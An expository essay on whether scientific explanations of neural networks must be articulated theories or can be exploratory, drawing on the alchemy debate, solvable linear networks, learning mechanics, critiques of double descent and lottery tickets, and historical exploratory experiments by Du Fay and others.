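# Whether scientific explanations of machine-learning models must be articulated theories or can be exploratory

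## What counts as an explanation of a machine-learning model

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from a programmer's rules. Engineers can build such models and measure how well they work without knowing why they work or why they sometimes fail. Researchers trying to explain the models disagree about what an explanation should look like. Some want an articulated theory, one stated precisely enough for other people to derive its predictions and know what would count against it. Others think the field is too young for this and defend exploratory work, in which researchers look for patterns, coin concepts and try out rough ideas on one model at a time. The disagreement mostly concerns neural networks, the kind of model behind today's image recognisers and chatbots.

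A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "fox", through a long series of simple calculations. In a basic design, the calculations are arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x and computes σ(Wx + b), where W is a table of numbers, b is another list, and σ is a fixed function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of W and b in all layers are the network's parameters, or weights. Large networks have billions of them. The numbers a layer outputs for a particular input are that layer's activations.

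Training is the procedure that sets the parameters. It starts from random values, measures the network's error L on a set of examples, and then changes all the parameters θ a little in the direction that lowers the error, over and over:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

The gradient ∇L measures how the error responds to each parameter, and η is the step size. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list four ingredients of any such system (an architecture, data, a task and a learning rule) and point out that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient during training. Few sciences have such access to what they study. They argue that these systems are hard to explain because they are complex, not because their workings are hidden.

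### A classifier that fails at night

An explanation of a network is an account of why or how it behaves as it does, not just a description of its behaviour. A hypothesis is a proposed explanation that nobody has adequately tested yet. A theory is a connected set of stated assumptions that yields predictions about many cases. Machine-learning papers use these words loosely.

Suppose a team trains a network to tell foxes from badgers in wildlife-camera photographs. It labels 95% of daytime pictures correctly, but only 60% of night pictures. Those two figures are an observation and, however accurate, do not explain anything.

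Someone on the team scrolls through the failures and notices that the night pictures have almost no colour. They guess that the network relies on colour, since foxes are orange and badgers are grey. This hunch offers a reason for the failures, but a loose one. Night pictures are also darker and grainier, and the training set may have held very few of them, so any of these could be the reason instead.

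To get further, the team has to state the idea in a form that a test could prove wrong. If missing colour causes the errors, removing the colour from daytime pictures without changing their brightness or sharpness should lower the score to about 60. Darkening daytime pictures while keeping their colour should leave it near 95. The team writes down both predictions, tests them on pictures that nobody has looked at, and gets scores of 62 and 94. It now has a tested hypothesis about one network, and evidence that darkness alone does not cause the errors. Grain might still cause some errors, which neither edit would reveal.

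A general theory would instead start with assumptions about training. It might propose that a network comes to rely on whichever property separates the training examples soonest, and that it stops learning other properties once the error is low. Combined with the fact that colour separates foxes from badgers very quickly, these assumptions imply the night failures. They also imply predictions about networks the team has never studied. For example, if every fox in another collection stood in snow, a network trained on it should fail on foxes in grass.

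Across the four stages, explanations become both more fully stated and better tested, but an explanation can be strong in one respect and weak in the other. Suppose a colleague proposes that the network's score is 95 − 0.35s, where s is the percentage of pixels with almost no colour. The formula precisely predicts a score of 77.5 for pictures with half their pixels colourless, but if nobody has checked it, it has no support. Now suppose the team puts lamps at thirty camera sites and the score recovers at every one. The claim "something about poor light causes the errors" is then well supported and useful, but too vague to tell whether it covers fog.

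So a demand for "more rigorous" explanations could mean that they should be stated more fully or tested better, and people who agree on one may disagree on the other. The two are partly linked, because few outcomes could count against a vague claim. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines from the COSEAL research network, recommends that a hypothesis be specific enough for an experiment to reject it definitively. This sets a minimum for how fully a testable explanation must be stated. The colour hypothesis met that minimum, which is well short of a general theory.

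Scrolling through the failures was exploratory research, which looks for patterns, concepts and hypotheses without a fixed hypothesis to test. The two edits were confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis that the researchers fixed before examining the data. The team can't test the colour idea on the pictures that suggested it, because those pictures would fit the idea whether or not it was true. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) argues that repeating an exploratory study does not make it confirmatory, because discovery and testing need different designs.

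Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, treat exploratory and confirmatory research as ends of a continuum and say that machine learning needs both. In their account, a typical paper introduces a new method and reports that it beats older ones, often on datasets that favour it and after tuning it more carefully than the others. They think most such work is exploratory, even though it looks like a test, and that presenting it as confirmation is one reason so many results fail to replicate.

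### The full arithmetic of a network

An account can be as precise and accurate as possible and still be of little use. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the standard example. Given the parameters of the fox-and-badger network and one night picture, anyone with enough patience can calculate every activation, layer by layer, and arrive at the same wrong label as the network. Calculating the error and its gradient then gives the next value of every parameter in training. This account is precise and predicts every output. Jeffares and van der Schaar grant that it is, in a trivial sense, a perfect explanation.

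They find the arithmetic lacking in usefulness because, for many open problems, it provides no general principle that leads to practical advances. The night failures are an example. The team can answer a "what if" question by removing the colour from a picture and redoing the arithmetic, but only for one picture at a time. The list of multiplications doesn't identify colour as what matters, and nothing in it carries over to the next network, whose parameters will be different. However, usefulness depends on who wants the explanation, and an engineer looking for a numerical fault may want exactly this list.

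Length may be another reason that a full list of a network's weights fails as an explanation. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They can inspect every weight, but nobody they know feels they grasp how the network works. In their view, understanding has so far always required a compact description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player needs only three rules to never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, though people have long written instruction books for it.

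*Mathematical Informatics* (2026) builds the same requirement into the definition of an algorithm. A complete list of a network's matrices is not an informative description. Explaining the network, in the strong sense used in the argument, means describing its computation in a substantially more compact form, and how much more compact is partly a matter of choice. Simon and colleagues make the point with the example of a map, which would be as big as the world at full resolution and of little use.

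Lillicrap and Kording suspect that for many tasks, no short account of the trained network exists, because the network has to store a great many particular facts about the world, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns hold them. Networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, could not readily be shrunk below about 100,000 parameters, which is still too many for a human to read. Lillicrap and Kording advise studying the training procedure instead, which is short. Simon and colleagues, writing seven years later, are more hopeful that there are regularities beneath the complexity. But the regularities they mean mostly concern training and coarse averages, so the two groups recommend rather similar work.

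### The alchemy exchange

The dispute took its modern form in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi of Google accepted a "test of time" award at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then known as NIPS). In his acceptance talk, written with Ben Recht, he said that machine learning had become alchemy. Synced (2017) reported the remark and the angry response from Yann LeCun of Facebook.

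*An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), a follow-up post on Recht's site, clarifies the charge of alchemy. It explains that "alchemy" was meant to describe a method that gets practical results, not to insult, and that "rigour" meant better experiments first, with more mathematical theory a distant second. The post calls for controlled experiments like those a physicist runs on a puzzling system, instead of "trying things until they work", and explicitly does not ask anyone to invent more slowly.

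The post also corrects one of the talk's examples. To show how fragile the methods were, the talk had cited a case in which training broke after a change in how the software rounded numbers. A colleague then found that the rounding had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1, which led to divisions by zero. This was an ordinary bug, and the arithmetic was enough to explain it. Two other examples still stand. In those, adding the same numbers in a different order could lead to a dramatically different training result, which no simple mistake explains.

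In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory of them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. Theorists, he said, prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance. He also thought the complaint was dangerous. By his account, researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove that training would converge, although the networks worked well in practice. He compared preferring methods because they come with proofs to looking for lost keys under the street light. He still called understanding a good thing and told Rahimi to help produce it.

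In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical approaches were important and did not think the problem was one of theory. He wanted experiments and theorems simple enough that a newcomer could learn from them what experts like LeCun knew by intuition.

The two sides were partly arguing about different questions. LeCun was defending the right to use methods that nobody could yet explain in theory, while Rahimi and Recht were mainly asking for better tests. LeCun's history is a fair reply to anyone who wants theory before use, but it gives no reason to skip a controlled experiment. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* describes a specific test that Rahimi and several colleagues later proposed at a conference in Vancouver, which was to delete the parts of an algorithm one at a time and see whether the whole still works. This resembles the colour test on the foxes and badgers, and it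 needs no general theory.

The comparison to alchemy persisted. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Deep Learning* page announces a panel, "Alchemy or Science?", that brought LeCun and other researchers together to discuss whether the field's standards had slipped. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) asks why critics make the charge of alchemy against deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses many-layered networks, but not against medicine or neuroscience, which also lack complete theories.

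Nguyen's answer has two parts. First, deep learning has no settled levels of explanation. A chemist usually knows whether a question is about atoms or molecules, but when a network fails at night, the reason might lie in single units, the interaction of layers, the training procedure or the photographs, and researchers have no systematic framework for dividing up the question. Second, networks form internal quantities with no obvious meaning, unlike an electron's mass and spin. As a result, several explanations often fit the same behaviour, and researchers propose many of them only after the fact.

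Nguyen also separates conceptual rigour (clear terms and assumptions) from epistemic rigour (reproducible findings, predictions and explanations). This is close to the distinction between stating an account well and testing it well. A third kind, operational rigour, is reliable performance in practice. In Nguyen's view, it has taken the place of understanding in deep learning because developers can train directly towards a better score without knowing what produced it. This complaint is sharper than the one from 2017 because Nguyen gives a reason why the pressure to explain is weak.

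Almost everyone in this literature accepts explanations that fall short of a finished theory but requires more than a plausible story. Simon and colleagues want a mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, but say it should not try to describe everything. Jeffares and van der Schaar value broad theories more than narrow ones, but they also ask journals and conferences to reward systematic exploratory studies. In both papers, an explanation's value comes mostly from its place in a general theory.

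A different view is that exploration must come first, because researchers cannot state good hypotheses about things for which they have no concepts. Philosophers of science call such work exploratory experimentation, and Herrmann and colleagues want machine-learning researchers to give it more credit. A third view accepts partial explanations if researchers label them as partial and say what would show them to be false. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), which fits this third view, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt allow a paper to aim at theory, at understanding through careful experiments or at a working system, and ask above all that it serve its readers by communicating clearly.

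## The view that explanations should belong to a general theory

The fox-and-badger team produced a tested explanation of one network. If a colleague then trains a network to sort owls and it fails in fog, the colour hypothesis will help little, and somebody will have to examine the failures again. People who want explanations to belong to a general theory think this is a poor way to do science. They would rather derive each behaviour from a theory of training, so that every derivation that matched an experiment would support the others.

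Simon and colleagues argue that such a theory is already emerging. Their argument is easier to judge with a worked example, and the standard example is more than ten years old.

### A prediction made before any training run

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied networks without the fixed function σ in each layer. Two such layers compute W₂W₁x. Because W₂W₁ is itself a table of numbers, the network can't represent anything that a single layer couldn't. Its training is still complicated, because gradient descent changes the two tables separately and how fast each one changes depends on the other.

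Suppose a network has to report two things about an animal, its species and its age, from two measurements, colour and size. The team has rescaled the measurements so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally. Colour predicts species with strength s = 4, size predicts age with strength s = 1, and there are no other links. (With many inputs and outputs, a standard calculation called the singular value decomposition splits the correlations into separate patterns like these, each with its own s.)

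In the simplest case, each pattern runs through one weight in the first layer, w₁, and one in the second, w₂. Their product a = w₁w₂ is the strength that the network currently gives the pattern, and the pattern adds ½(s − a)² to the error. Gradient descent with very small steps then gives

dw₁/dt = w₂(s − a)

dw₂/dt = w₁(s − a)

Each weight's speed is proportional to the other weight. While both are near zero, neither moves much, however large the error is. The product rule gives da/dt = (w₁² + w₂²)(s − a). If the two weights start out equal they stay equal, so w₁² and w₂² are both a, and

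da/dt = 2a(s − a)

This is the equation for a population growing towards a limit. The strength a creeps up, then shoots up, then levels off at s. If it starts at a₀, it reaches half its final value at

t = (1/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1)

With a₀ = 0.001, the network has half learned the species pattern at about t = 1.04 and the age pattern at about t = 3.45. One unit of time is 1/η training steps, so with a step size of 0.0005 these times fall near steps 2,070 and 6,900. The solution gives these numbers without any training, and it also gives the shape of the curve. The species pattern takes 0.76 units of time to reach a tenth of its final strength and only another 0.55 to reach nine tenths, by which time the age pattern has hardly begun. The error would therefore plateau, drop, plateau and drop again.

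Researchers had already seen such plateaus in simulations. The derivation shows that they occur because two small weights slow each other's growth. It also shows that learning time is roughly inversely proportional to s, a rule that nobody could infer from a single plot.

This result is mathematically certain for a network that meets all the assumptions. Whether it also holds when they are false, as they are for nearly every real network, is an empirical question. The derivation needs a network without σ, uncorrelated inputs, patterns that start out in separate channels, equal starting weights and tiny steps. Saxe and colleagues relaxed some of these. They made a dataset of 32 items, each with 1,000 properties generated from a branching tree, and trained linear networks on it from small random weights, so that the patterns interfered with each other. They also trained a network with a σ.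 In both cases the formula approximated the learning curves reasonably well, though learning happened somewhat later than it predicted. They warned that the match for the nonlinear network was "likely to be problem dependent", and one artificial task is weak evidence for a more general claim.

Later work gives better grounds for thinking that the model applies beyond its first case. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) applies the same linear networks to how people acquire concepts, a process researchers had previously simulated with more complex networks. *Neural networks* (2023) reports that design choices that work for deep linear models in self-supervised learning (training without human labels) also work for their highly nonlinear counterparts. In the original derivation, the quantity w₁² − w₂² never changes during training, which is why equal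 weights stay equal. Saxe and colleagues traced this to a symmetry, in which doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves their product unchanged. Many nonlinear networks also have symmetries, and Simon and colleagues describe how later researchers used them to find conserved quantities in those networks.

Linear networks, however, do badly on complicated real problems because depth adds nothing to what they can represent. They also don't reproduce the process suggested earlier to explain the night failures, in which a network learns colour first and then neglects everything else. If colour and ear shape both predict species, the calculation above merges them into a single pattern, and the network learns the two together. To explain how colour could crowd out shape, a theorist would have to drop some of the model's simplifications and would probably lose most of its exactness.

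According to *Neural networks*, an exact solution for networks of any depth and data of any structure is a gold standard of understanding. So far, researchers can meet that standard mainly for networks that nobody would use in practice.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues named learning mechanics after classical, statistical and quantum mechanics. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic commentary by a researcher in the area, quotes their main requirements. The theory should be mathematical, calculate from first principles, agree closely with experiments, rest on tested approximations, and eventually be useful across machine learning. Simon and colleagues also want it to concern training, describe coarse averages instead of individual weights, and make numerical predictions that an experiment could refute. The linear network meets most of these requirements but falls short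 on realism and usefulness.

Solvable models like it are one of their five lines of evidence. Another is the study of limits. The ideal gas law assumes infinitely many particles and still describes a real balloon, and theorists hope that networks with infinitely many units per layer will similarly describe real networks. They found that these infinite networks train in one of two ways, depending on how strongly the designer scales down the output. In "lazy" training, the weights and activations barely change, although the output does. In "rich" training, the activations adapt to the data. The same distinction appears in small networks. In one experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, a network of 200 units learned to copy a network of three. When its output was multiplied by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the three directions that the smaller network used. When its output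 was multiplied by 30, the weights hardly moved, but the error still fell.

Theorists solved the lazy case first because it is easier. Simon and colleagues think it is probably the wrong one to study, since useful networks change internally. They also believe that real networks are rough approximations to infinite ones, an assumption that much of this work depends on. Even an unproved assumption like this can be articulated, since they state it openly and specify what would refute it, a general benefit of finite size that nobody could get in any other way.

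Their third kind of evidence is simple laws that experimenters found before anyone could derive them, as Kepler found his laws of planetary motion before Newton explained them. Examples include the scaling laws that relate a model's error to its size, data and computing power, and the tendency of training to stay near the "edge of stability". A neater example is neural collapse, in which a classifier's internal activations for each class cluster tightly around their average late in training, and the class averages spread out as evenly as geometry allows. With three classes, the averages form an equilateral triangle. Theorists later showed that this arrangement minimises a common error measure when training also slightly penalises large weights.

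The work on training settings, or hyperparameters, has the clearest practical use. The best step size for a small network is usually wrong for a large one, and searching for the best value at full size takes a lot of computation. A method called maximal update parametrisation uses the theory of wide networks to adjust the settings as width changes. Simon and colleagues show results for language models of several widths, in which the best step size fell as width increased under the usual scheme but stayed almost constant under the new one. Engineers can therefore tune a small model and use the same step size for a larger one. However, the theory describes very wide networks and doesn't fully account for how well the method works at the widths people use.

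Finally, different models can behave alike, which is called universality. Image generators with quite different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and the internal representations of language and vision models seem to grow more alike as the models improve. If many systems behave alike, the cause is presumably something they share, and a theory could leave out the rest. Simon and colleagues concede that nobody knows how far this extends, and that recent work found that the similarity depends heavily on how it is measured.

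These five lines of evidence don't support the conclusion equally. Universality and empirical laws show that there is something orderly to explain, but not that we can explain it. Solvable models do provide explanations, but mostly of systems simpler than the networks people care about. Only the work on training settings goes from assumptions to a prediction that people can use on a large model. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* suggests the harder test of calculating a scaling law's exponent in advance. The exponent depends on the data, the architecture and the training method together, and no theory can yet predict it reliably in realistic settings.

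### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues don't expect learning mechanics to replace other ways of studying networks. They compare it to physics. They compare mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network by finding the internal parts and steps that produce its behaviour, to biology. They compare the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. Learning mechanics is too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. Nobody can write down a formula that tells dogs from cats by their pixels, which is why people train networks to do it.

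The comparison contains what may be the best argument for wanting a theory, which is that a theory of training could predict when the assumptions behind interpretability research hold and when they fail. Interpretability researchers look for features, the properties of the input that a network is thought to represent internally. They usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, that it sits in an identifiable part of the network, that only a few features matter for any one input, and that complicated features are built out of simpler ones. Any of these assumptions may be true of one network and false of another, and researchers who search for directions will tend to report directions. Knowing when the assumptions should hold would affect the credibility of many separate findings at once.

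Simon and colleagues also borrow the biologists' saying that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. They hope the parts of a trained network will make sense in light of the training that produced them. In return, interpretability gives theorists specific things to derive, such as the internal calculations small networks develop for arithmetic.

The evolution analogy supports the general view better than it supports their programme. Evolution by natural selection unifies biology, but biologists didn't derive it from physics, and Darwin stated it without equations. The theory that unifies explanations of networks might likewise be about features and data and have little to do with averages over weights. A reader commenting on *Quick Paper Review*, a critical review of the paper on the forum LessWrong, made a similar point by asking whether there will be a theory of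 biology.

### Whether such a theory is possible and worth having

Many people think the search for a theory of neural networks is hopeless, because able researchers have looked for decades and would surely have found one if it existed. Simon and colleagues answer that networks have only recently become successful enough to give researchers interesting things to measure, and that many more people, from more disciplines, now work on the problem. They add that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. This is a good answer to the claim that a theory is impossible, but it gives no reason to expect one soon.

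A related worry is that theorists understand only very simple networks, which are nothing like large language models. In the near term, Simon and colleagues hope only for "local theories" of parts of the system, such as how to set the step size, and not for an account of the whole model. Some people say instead that the real mystery is in the data. Simon and colleagues agree that the field needs a theory of data, and they want it alongside a theory of learning.

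Others ask why people should work on a theory when AI systems may soon do the theorising. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand. The second reply is a forecast that could easily be wrong, while the third applies whether people or AI systems find the theory.

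*Quick Paper Review* finds a stronger case for some theory than for a broad or useful one. Its author complains that researchers have mainly used learning mechanics to derive what everyone already knew, and reports that engineers who build language models have not found this kind of academic theory useful. The author accepts the method for transferring step sizes as an exception, but says people could have found it by experiment or with a much simpler model. In the discussion below the review, the author adds that toy models of superposition (storing more features than a network has units) have arguably achieved more with far less mathematics.

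The complaint about known results is partly justified. Theorists who already know the answer can adjust their assumptions until they derive it, which makes the match weaker evidence for the theory than it seems. The derivation of neural collapse may have this problem. The complaint applies only in part to the analysis of the linear network, which derived familiar plateaus but also gave a new formula for their timing. Deriving a known fact can still explain it, as Newton explained orbits that Kepler had already described.

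The review's objection about breadth is harder to answer. Learning mechanics offers no way to work out which algorithm a given network has learned, or to audit that network. The wildlife team could have a complete theory of average training behaviour and still not know why their own classifier fails at night. Simon and colleagues would reasonably leave that question to interpretability, but then their title overstates what learning mechanics could achieve even if it succeeded.

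### Narrow hypotheses and the prime-number theory

Jeffares and van der Schaar reach a similar preference from the opposite direction, starting with work they consider wasted. Researchers have written a great deal about several famous deep learning puzzles that rarely matter to people who build real systems. By June 2025, the three papers that introduced double descent, grokking and the lottery ticket hypothesis had 7,272 citations between them, and 149 papers at a single conference in 2024 mentioned at least one of the three.

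Jeffares and van der Schaar divide explanations of such puzzles into narrow ad hoc hypotheses and broad explanatory theories. A narrow ad hoc hypothesis is made to fit one surprising observation and has no reliable implications for anything else. They take the idea from the philosopher Karl Popper, who criticised scientists for patching a failing theory with extra assumptions that nobody could test. A broad explanatory theory concerns something general, such as how error changes as models grow. A puzzle is useful because it can confirm, correct or refute such a theory. They treat the two kinds of explanation as ends of a spectrum and admit that placing an explanation on it takes judgement.

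To show how easy it is to produce a bad explanation, they invented one. They rounded every parameter of a network to a whole number and counted the primes. In examples of double descent and of grokking (a delay between memorising the training examples and doing well on new ones), the count closely tracked the network's performance on new data, averaged over ten runs, without using test labels. They also made up a mechanism, in which training subtly favours prime weights because of hidden arithmetic symmetries in the data.

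Zero and one aren't prime, and weights that start near zero round to zero. In the grokking example, the weights grow later in training, at about the time that performance improves, so primes appear then. In the double descent example, the number of parameters also grows, so more of them can be prime. Jeffares and van der Schaar add that a less silly explanation, based on the size of the weights, might not teach anyone much either.

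They call the prime theory technically true but useless, which seems too generous. The count does track performance, but the proposed mechanism is almost certainly false, and a simple example shows that the count doesn't determine performance. In a network whose σ replaces negative numbers with zero, if we multiply all the weights and offsets feeding one layer by ten and divide the weights leading out of it by ten, every output stays the same, and so does the score on new data, but the number of primes can change enormously.

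The prime-weights example has two separate faults, since it is both narrow and untested. The colour hypothesis about the wildlife classifier was also narrow, because it concerned one network, but it made a correct prediction about edited pictures. The main problem with the prime-weights explanation is that it would fail an equivalent test. An argument against narrow explanations that pass such tests needs a different basis, and Jeffares and van der Schaar base theirs on usefulness.

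### Double descent and lottery tickets

According to the textbook account, a model with too few parameters misses the pattern in the data, and one with too many fits the noise. Error on new data should therefore follow a U-shaped curve, falling and then rising as the number of parameters grows. In some networks, however, the error falls again as the number keeps growing, a phenomenon called double descent.

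Jeffares and van der Schaar doubt that double descent needs its own explanation. The number of parameters may be a poor measure of a network's complexity. The second descent isn't expected to appear when engineers take ordinary precautions against memorising, such as stopping training early, and large studies of language models generally don't show it. Engineers therefore have little to gain from a theory of double descent alone. Jeffares and van der Schaar still consider the puzzle valuable because it made researchers rethink the textbook trade-off and the role of memorising in learning. If error can fall again, enlarging a model that seems to have passed its best size may be worthwhile. Simon and colleagues provide an example of the approach Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend. They list double descent among several phenomena that one family of solvable models captures, so the explanation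 comes from a framework that also makes predictions about other things.

According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that could reach the same accuracy if trained alone. Researchers demonstrate this by training the large network, deleting the less important weights, resetting the remaining weights to their starting values and training again. Training might take much less computation if researchers could identify the small network beforehand. But they have to train the large network first to find it, and nobody has found a practical way around this. It is also unclear how much time current hardware would save on a network with most of its weights missing.

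Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that the lottery ticket hypothesis is probably true but think that searching for tickets has been a poor use of effort. They quote Jonathan Frankle, who first proposed the hypothesis, saying in 2023 that people should no longer work on lottery tickets as a research area. They credit the idea with influencing other ways of making networks more efficient, including methods that store weights less precisely or adjust only a few of them.

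### Judging usefulness in advance

All of these verdicts were made in hindsight. Jeffares and van der Schaar raise an obvious objection, that research is speculative and nobody can know beforehand which explanation will prove useful. They reply that an estimate can be noisy without being random. Funding bodies choose between proposals and researchers choose between problems, and Jeffares and van der Schaar believe these choices do better than chance.

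This is probably right as far as it goes, but Jeffares and van der Schaar's evidence for it is weak. Funders try to predict usefulness, but that doesn't show that they succeed. Their own examples also count against it. In 2019, research on lottery tickets would have scored very well on expected usefulness, because people expected it to make training cheaper for everybody. It didn't, and the benefits came from somewhere else. Jeffares and van der Schaar say that much of the practical value of research on these puzzles arrived as a by-product. If so, somebody who had ranked projects by expected benefit might have picked the right project for the wrong reason, or skipped it.

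A safer version of their advice relies on one question from their checklist for researchers, which is what an explanation predicts beyond the setup in which they found it. Anyone can answer that today by deriving a prediction and testing it. The prime theory fails immediately, and the formula for the linear network does fairly well. The question still favours broad explanations over narrow ones, but nobody has to guess what engineers will want in ten years.

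Neither paper limits explanation to finished theories. Simon and colleagues tell newcomers to run experiments often, partly to find phenomena worth explaining, and they count laws found by experiment as progress even before anyone has derived them. Jeffares and van der Schaar want researchers to describe a phenomenon thoroughly, including where it appears and what makes it stronger, as part of explaining it. They also limit their complaint to puzzles that rarely arise in practice. When a problem affects real systems, they accept that solving it may be well worth the effort even if researchers learn nothing more general from it. A wildlife classifier that mislabels four in ten night pictures is one such problem.

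## The view that exploration must come first

The wildlife team reached a testable hypothesis quickly because everybody already has words for colour, brightness and grain, but nobody has such a vocabulary for the inside of a network. A researcher who compares a layer's activations across photographs may notice a regularity without being able to describe it, let alone derive a prediction about it. Defenders of exploration regard this as normal for a young science. Nobody can state a theory until somebody has found the right concepts for it, and these defenders think experiments are a major way to find them.

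### Experiments without a theory to test

When scientists have no theory of a subject, or even adequate concepts for describing it, they often do what Steinle (1997), in *Entering New Fields*, called exploratory experimentation. They vary many conditions, find out which ones make a difference, look for stable rules that connect them, and revise their concepts until they can state those rules. For much of the twentieth century, philosophers had given experiments only one role, which was to test existing hypotheses.

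Richard Burian used the same term that year in *Exploratory Experimentation and the Role of Histochemical Techniques* (1997), a study of the embryologist Jean Brachet. Brachet wanted to know where and when nucleic acids appeared in cells. Chemists had sorted these substances into an animal kind and a kind found in plants and yeast, but Brachet found both in the same cells. According to Burian, whom Beauchemin and Staley quote in *The epistemological significance of exploratory experimentation*, such findings were trustworthy because Brachet checked several techniques for locating a substance against one another. He could therefore say where a substance was without knowing what it did.

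The discovery of two kinds of electricity illustrates the procedure step by step. In the early eighteenth century, "electricity" meant the power of some rubbed materials, such as amber and glass, to attract light objects. Investigators kept lists of which materials had this power and which lacked it. A few people had reported that electric bodies could also repel things, but others disputed this. In December 1733, Charles Du Fay, a chemist in Paris, reported a year of experiments on electricity in *A Letter from Mons. Du Fay*.

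He heated every material he could think of and then rubbed it with cloth. All of them became electric except metals and things that were liquid or went soft. Boxwood had to be nearly burning, while cork needed only moderate heat. Most materials on the old list of non-electrics were there because people had not tried hard enough to electrify them.

Stephen Gray, an English experimenter, had written that how strongly bodies attract depends on their colour. Du Fay hung nine silk ribbons in a row and brought an electrified glass tube near them. It attracted the black ribbon first, then the white one, and the red one last, which seemed to confirm Gray's claim. But the black and white ribbons were no longer attracted more strongly when he warmed them, and all the ribbons behaved alike when he wetted them. He also found no differences when he cast the colours of a prism onto white gauze. He concluded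 that the dyes, not the colours, had made the difference. The wildlife team edited daytime pictures for the same purpose, to separate two things that usually occur together.

Du Fay then found a rule about repulsion that made sense of many confusing reports. An electric body attracts a body that isn't electric, passes some electricity to it, and then repels it. A flake of gold leaf would fly to the tube, jump away and float above it. If the flake touched something else, it lost its electricity and the tube attracted it again.

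According to this rule, any other electric body should also have repelled the floating flake. Rubbed glass did, but rubbed copal, a resin, attracted it, and Du Fay was thoroughly disconcerted. After many more trials, he proposed that there were "two distinct Electricities, very different from one another". Glass, rock crystal and wool had the vitreous kind, and amber, copal, silk and paper had the resinous kind. Bodies repel each other if they have the same kind and attract each other if they have different kinds.

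The new concept made new tests possible. To classify an unknown material, an experimenter could electrify it and bring it near an electrified silk thread, which was known to be resinous. Du Fay also found that electricity stayed the same kind when it passed from one body to another. An ivory ball electrified by the glass tube repelled whatever the tube repelled, while one electrified by a cylinder of resin attracted those things.

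Du Fay added the condition that both bodies had to be strongly electrified, because otherwise they might attract each other whatever their kinds. If two silk threads had attracted each other, he could have said that one was too weakly electrified. But he had no such excuse for an unexpected repulsion, so if wool had repelled silk, that would have counted against the rule. His account was therefore articulated well enough to be shown wrong, although he had no theory of what electricity was.

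The concept lasted, and within a few years textbooks presented the two kinds of electricity as a plain fact of experience. Benjamin Franklin later explained them as a surplus and a shortage of a single fluid, while others believed in two fluids, but both sides took the two kinds for granted. Du Fay also thought the kind depended only on the material, but later experimenters found that it also depended on what they rubbed the material with.

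Steinle's *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* (2016) calls times like this, when scientists are unsure of their basic concepts and settle on new ones, "formative periods". Its main example began in 1820, when Hans Christian Ørsted found that an electric current turns a compass needle. Other researchers repeated the experiment easily but struggled to describe it, because their usual concepts of attraction and repulsion didn't seem to fit. Some needed half a page just to say how they had arranged a battery, a wire and a needle. By the end of 1821, exploration had led André-Marie Ampère to the concept of forces acting at a distance between tiny pieces of current, and Michael Faraday to the concept of lines of force. Researchers could work with either approach, but the two were incompatible, and physicists were still arguing over the resulting theories decades later.

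### The part that theory plays

Du Fay took his glass tube, the idea of an electric body and many of his questions from earlier experimenters. Even reading a thermometer depends on a concept of temperature, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* points out, so no experiment is entirely free of theory.

Philosophers of exploratory experimentation mostly accept this. According to Beauchemin and Staley, one common view is that exploratory experiments lack only a theory of the thing under study. Kevin Elliott (2007), who used nanotechnology as a case study, allowed theory to provide background information, a starting point or a foil. Gray's claim about colour was such a foil, since Du Fay used it to decide what to vary and ended up rejecting it.

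Instruments also affect how much people explore. Franklin (2005), in *Exploratory Experiments*, used examples from biology to argue that "wide" instruments can make exploration the more efficient choice. These instruments measure many things at once, so a biologist can record the activity of thousands of genes instead of picking one to test. Neural networks are an extreme case because an experimenter can easily record every activation.

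Searches in particle physics are evidence against the idea that exploration lacks a theory of its target. In some searches at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, physicists look for something that a specific new theory predicts. In others, they look for any departure from what they expect in certain kinds of collision, whatever its cause. The second kind is more exploratory, but physicists need a detailed theory of particles to know what to expect. Beauchemin and Staley argue that a checklist of an experiment's features won't separate the two kinds in a useful way. In their account, a search is exploratory because of its aims and the way those aims affect the experimenters' choices, including which mistakes they are willing to risk. A researcher who screens thousands of network units for anything odd can accept many false alarms if a later check will catch them,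 but one who announces that missing colour causes the night failures has to be more careful to avoid a false claim.

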